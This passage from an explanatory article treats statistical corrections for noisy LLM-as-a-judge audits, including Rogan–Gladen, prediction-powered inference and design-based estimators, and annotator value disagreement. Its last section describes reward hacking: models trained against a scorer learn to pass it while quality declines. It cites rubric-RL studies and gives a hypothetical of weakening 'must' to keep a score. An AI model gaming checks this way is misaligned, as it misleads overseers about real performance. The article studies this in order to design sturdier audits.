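*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the flagged rate as the sum of correct flags and false alarms, then solving for the true rate. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the other figures.

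The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A test on 100 control edits could easily fail to rule out a specificity of 91%, at which the same flagged rate would imply that only 0.3% of edits were normative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. By its formula, 100 planted edits and 100 control edits would leave a margin of nearly five percentage points in this example, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of real pairs.

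Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, so extra controls help more than extra planted edits. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels suggests about seven controls per planted edit here. A two-point margin would then take roughly 590 controls and 85 planted edits, together more than the 456 real pairs, which people could have read instead. When the researchers tested seven model judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none would have given a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. A judge is still useful for finding edits to read, and better judges can make the correction worthwhile.

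### Correcting originals and edited versions

In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the classifier flagged 28% of the originals as hostile but only 17% of the edited versions, although 20% of both were hostile. Using each version's own error rates gives the right answer:

originals: (0.28 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.13 ÷ 0.65 = 20%

edited versions: (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 20%

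If the auditor used the originals' error rates to correct both the originals and the edited versions, the estimate for the edited versions would be 0.02 ÷ 0.65, or about 3%. The correction would increase the false drop from 11 points to 17.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar result with real data, from a comparison of two models' accuracy on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. A judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. A separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the judge was so poor at grading one of the models.

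Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group, along with the difference between the groups as a warning sign. But that difference can be small even when there is a problem, because a fall in sensitivity can offset a rise in specificity. In the hostility example, J is 0.65 for the originals and 0.60 for the edited versions, a small difference for such a large error. An auditor should also compare the groups' sensitivities and specificities.

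### Correcting from a random sample

The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on planted edits as on real ones. DeepSeek's sensitivity was 84% on bare edits but 22% on heavily rewritten texts. If an auditor used the 84% figure to correct results from heavily rewritten texts, a true rate of 5% would come out as about 1.3%, even with no false alarms.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a scorer's results on many texts with human labels for a random sample of them:

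corrected rate = flagged rate in all pairs − (flagged rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose a judge flags 9.25% of 10,000 pairs, and people read a random sample of 400. The judge flags 10% of the sample, but people find normative edits in only 5.5%, so the judge overstates the rate by 4.5 points. Subtracting this error from the judge's rate for all 10,000 pairs gives a corrected rate of 9.25 − 4.5 = 4.75%. The method also works for averages, such as a mean change in stance score.

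The sample for this correction must be random, with no planted edits. If half the labelled pairs were planted edits and half were controls, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 47.5% of them, 2.5 points below the true share of 50%. The correction would add those 2.5 points to the audit's estimate, raising it from 9.25% to 11.75% when the true rate is 5%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula can be used with planted edits, because it uses the error rates within each type of edit.

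When normative edits are rare, the basic version of prediction-powered inference may not save any work. With this judge, a two-point margin would take about 487 human labels, compared with 456 without a judge. A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human rate and applies only part of the judge's information:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all pairs − flagged rate in the sample)

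The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. Here the best value is about 0.48, which gives 5.5 + 0.48 × (9.25 − 10) ≈ 5.1%. With this weight, the number of labels needed would fall to about 270 if the judge could score an unlimited number of pairs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planning a study as if the judge's labels were human labels leads to samples that are too small.

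Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extends the idea to samples in which some texts are more likely to be chosen than others. An auditor could have people read one in five flagged pairs but only one in fifty of the rest. Each pair then gets an adjusted score:

adjusted score = judge's score + (human label − judge's score) ÷ chance of selection

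Pairs that nobody reads keep the judge's score. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless pair, it gives that pair a score of 1. If the pair had a 0.2 chance of being selected for human review, and a person reads it and labels it 0, its adjusted score is 1 + (0 − 1) ÷ 0.2 = −4. This offsets four similar unread pairs, which each keep a score of 1. The average of the adjusted scores is correct over repeated samples, however biased the judge is, as long as the auditor knows each pair's chance of selection and the human labels are right.

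The correction can matter even when the judge is accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### Whose judgement counts

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but writers, readers and measurements can disagree. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreement about style. They asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. The participants also wrote similar kinds of text without help. The researchers then compared the texts using embeddings trained to recognise an author's style.

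Editing moved the drafts towards each participant's style, but they remained much closer to the model's (effect size −1.43). Yet participants rated their edited drafts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone. Their ratings of individual texts correlated at only 0.24 with the measured similarity.

Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may have missed traces of the model's style, or that the embeddings measured features people don't consider part of their style. The comparison may also have exaggerated the gap, because it represented each person's style with only a couple of unassisted texts, written for different tasks from the edited drafts.

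Writers' own judgments of whether a text feels like theirs should count for more than an embedding-based measure. But writers have less authority over what their words convey to others. In one draft, the model had described someone as "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds", and the participant changed this to "an amazing man". Another writer might have overlooked the praise for generosity, and readers would still have taken it as the writer's view.

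An auditor can ask writers to state what they blame, praise or recommend before showing them the edit. Readers who haven't seen those statements can then report what each version conveys. If they find the writer's stated position in the original but a different one in the edited version, that is good evidence that the edit changed the values the text expresses. Recording the position first also prevents a fluent edit from influencing the writer's account of what they meant.

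### When annotators have different values

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them misread a sentence, and rereading it usually resolves this. More careful reading won't help when they disagree because their values differ, as they may over replacing "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants".

A majority vote makes the result depend on whom the auditor recruits. Suppose 80% of people in group A say that changing this label alters a text's values, but only 30% in group B do. If group A makes up 60% of the annotators, the overall figure is 60%. If it makes up 40%, the figure is 50%, although the edits and each group's opinions are the same.

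The correction methods don't solve this problem. Lee and colleagues assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved, and Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which annotators disagreed. Excluding such texts makes a scorer easier to test, but in an audit it could remove the edits that matter most.

More specific questions can reduce the disagreement. Annotators with opposite views on immigration may agree that the label changed and that one version sounds more critical, even if they disagree about which is neutral. The auditor should recruit annotators with a range of views and report agreement both within and between groups. High agreement within groups but low agreement between them suggests a difference in values, while low agreement everywhere suggests unclear instructions. If the difference persists, reporting a separate rate for each group is more honest than reporting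 an average.

### When developers train against the audit

A developer might use an audit's score as a training target, rewarding a model whenever the scorer finds no normative edit. The model could then learn to score well without preserving the writer's values. For example, if the scorer only checks that "must" remains, the model could change "Schools must publish their figures" to "Schools must, where practicable, publish their figures", which keeps the word but weakens the duty. A model could also get a perfect score by returning every text unchanged, so the audit should check that the model still corrects errors.

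Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a weaker model as a judge to reward answers that met a list of criteria. They also tracked scores from a stronger judge that played no part in the training. On a medical test, the weaker judge's score for one model climbed to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%, then fell while the weaker judge's score was still rising. On a science test, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

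A fixed bias in either judge could explain a constant gap between their scores, but not why one score rose while the other fell. The stronger judge's errors could have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers and found they had become more alike and more formulaic.

When the researchers varied the target by randomly ignoring 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, the stronger judge's score still declined, but less steeply. Late in training, it was up to 7 points higher than without this change.

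Training with a stronger judge also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a panel of three leading models checked each criterion that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. During medical training, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

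Even then, the answers got worse in ways the criteria didn't cover. Judges given the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges asked only about overall quality preferred the untrained one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A stronger judge using the same criteria would have missed the decline.

An audit therefore needs held-out measures that developers can't use in training and that differ in kind from the ones they can. A second stance classifier built on the same embeddings may not be different enough. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that optimising one machine translation quality metric also distorted the scores of related metrics that nobody had optimised.

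An auditor could publish the scoring method and some examples but keep a set of planted edits secret and replace that set regularly. People who have never seen the public criteria could also read a fresh random sample and say what each version recommends. If the public score keeps improving while these readers find as many changed recommendations as before, the developer has probably trained the model to pass the audit rather than to preserve what writers mean.
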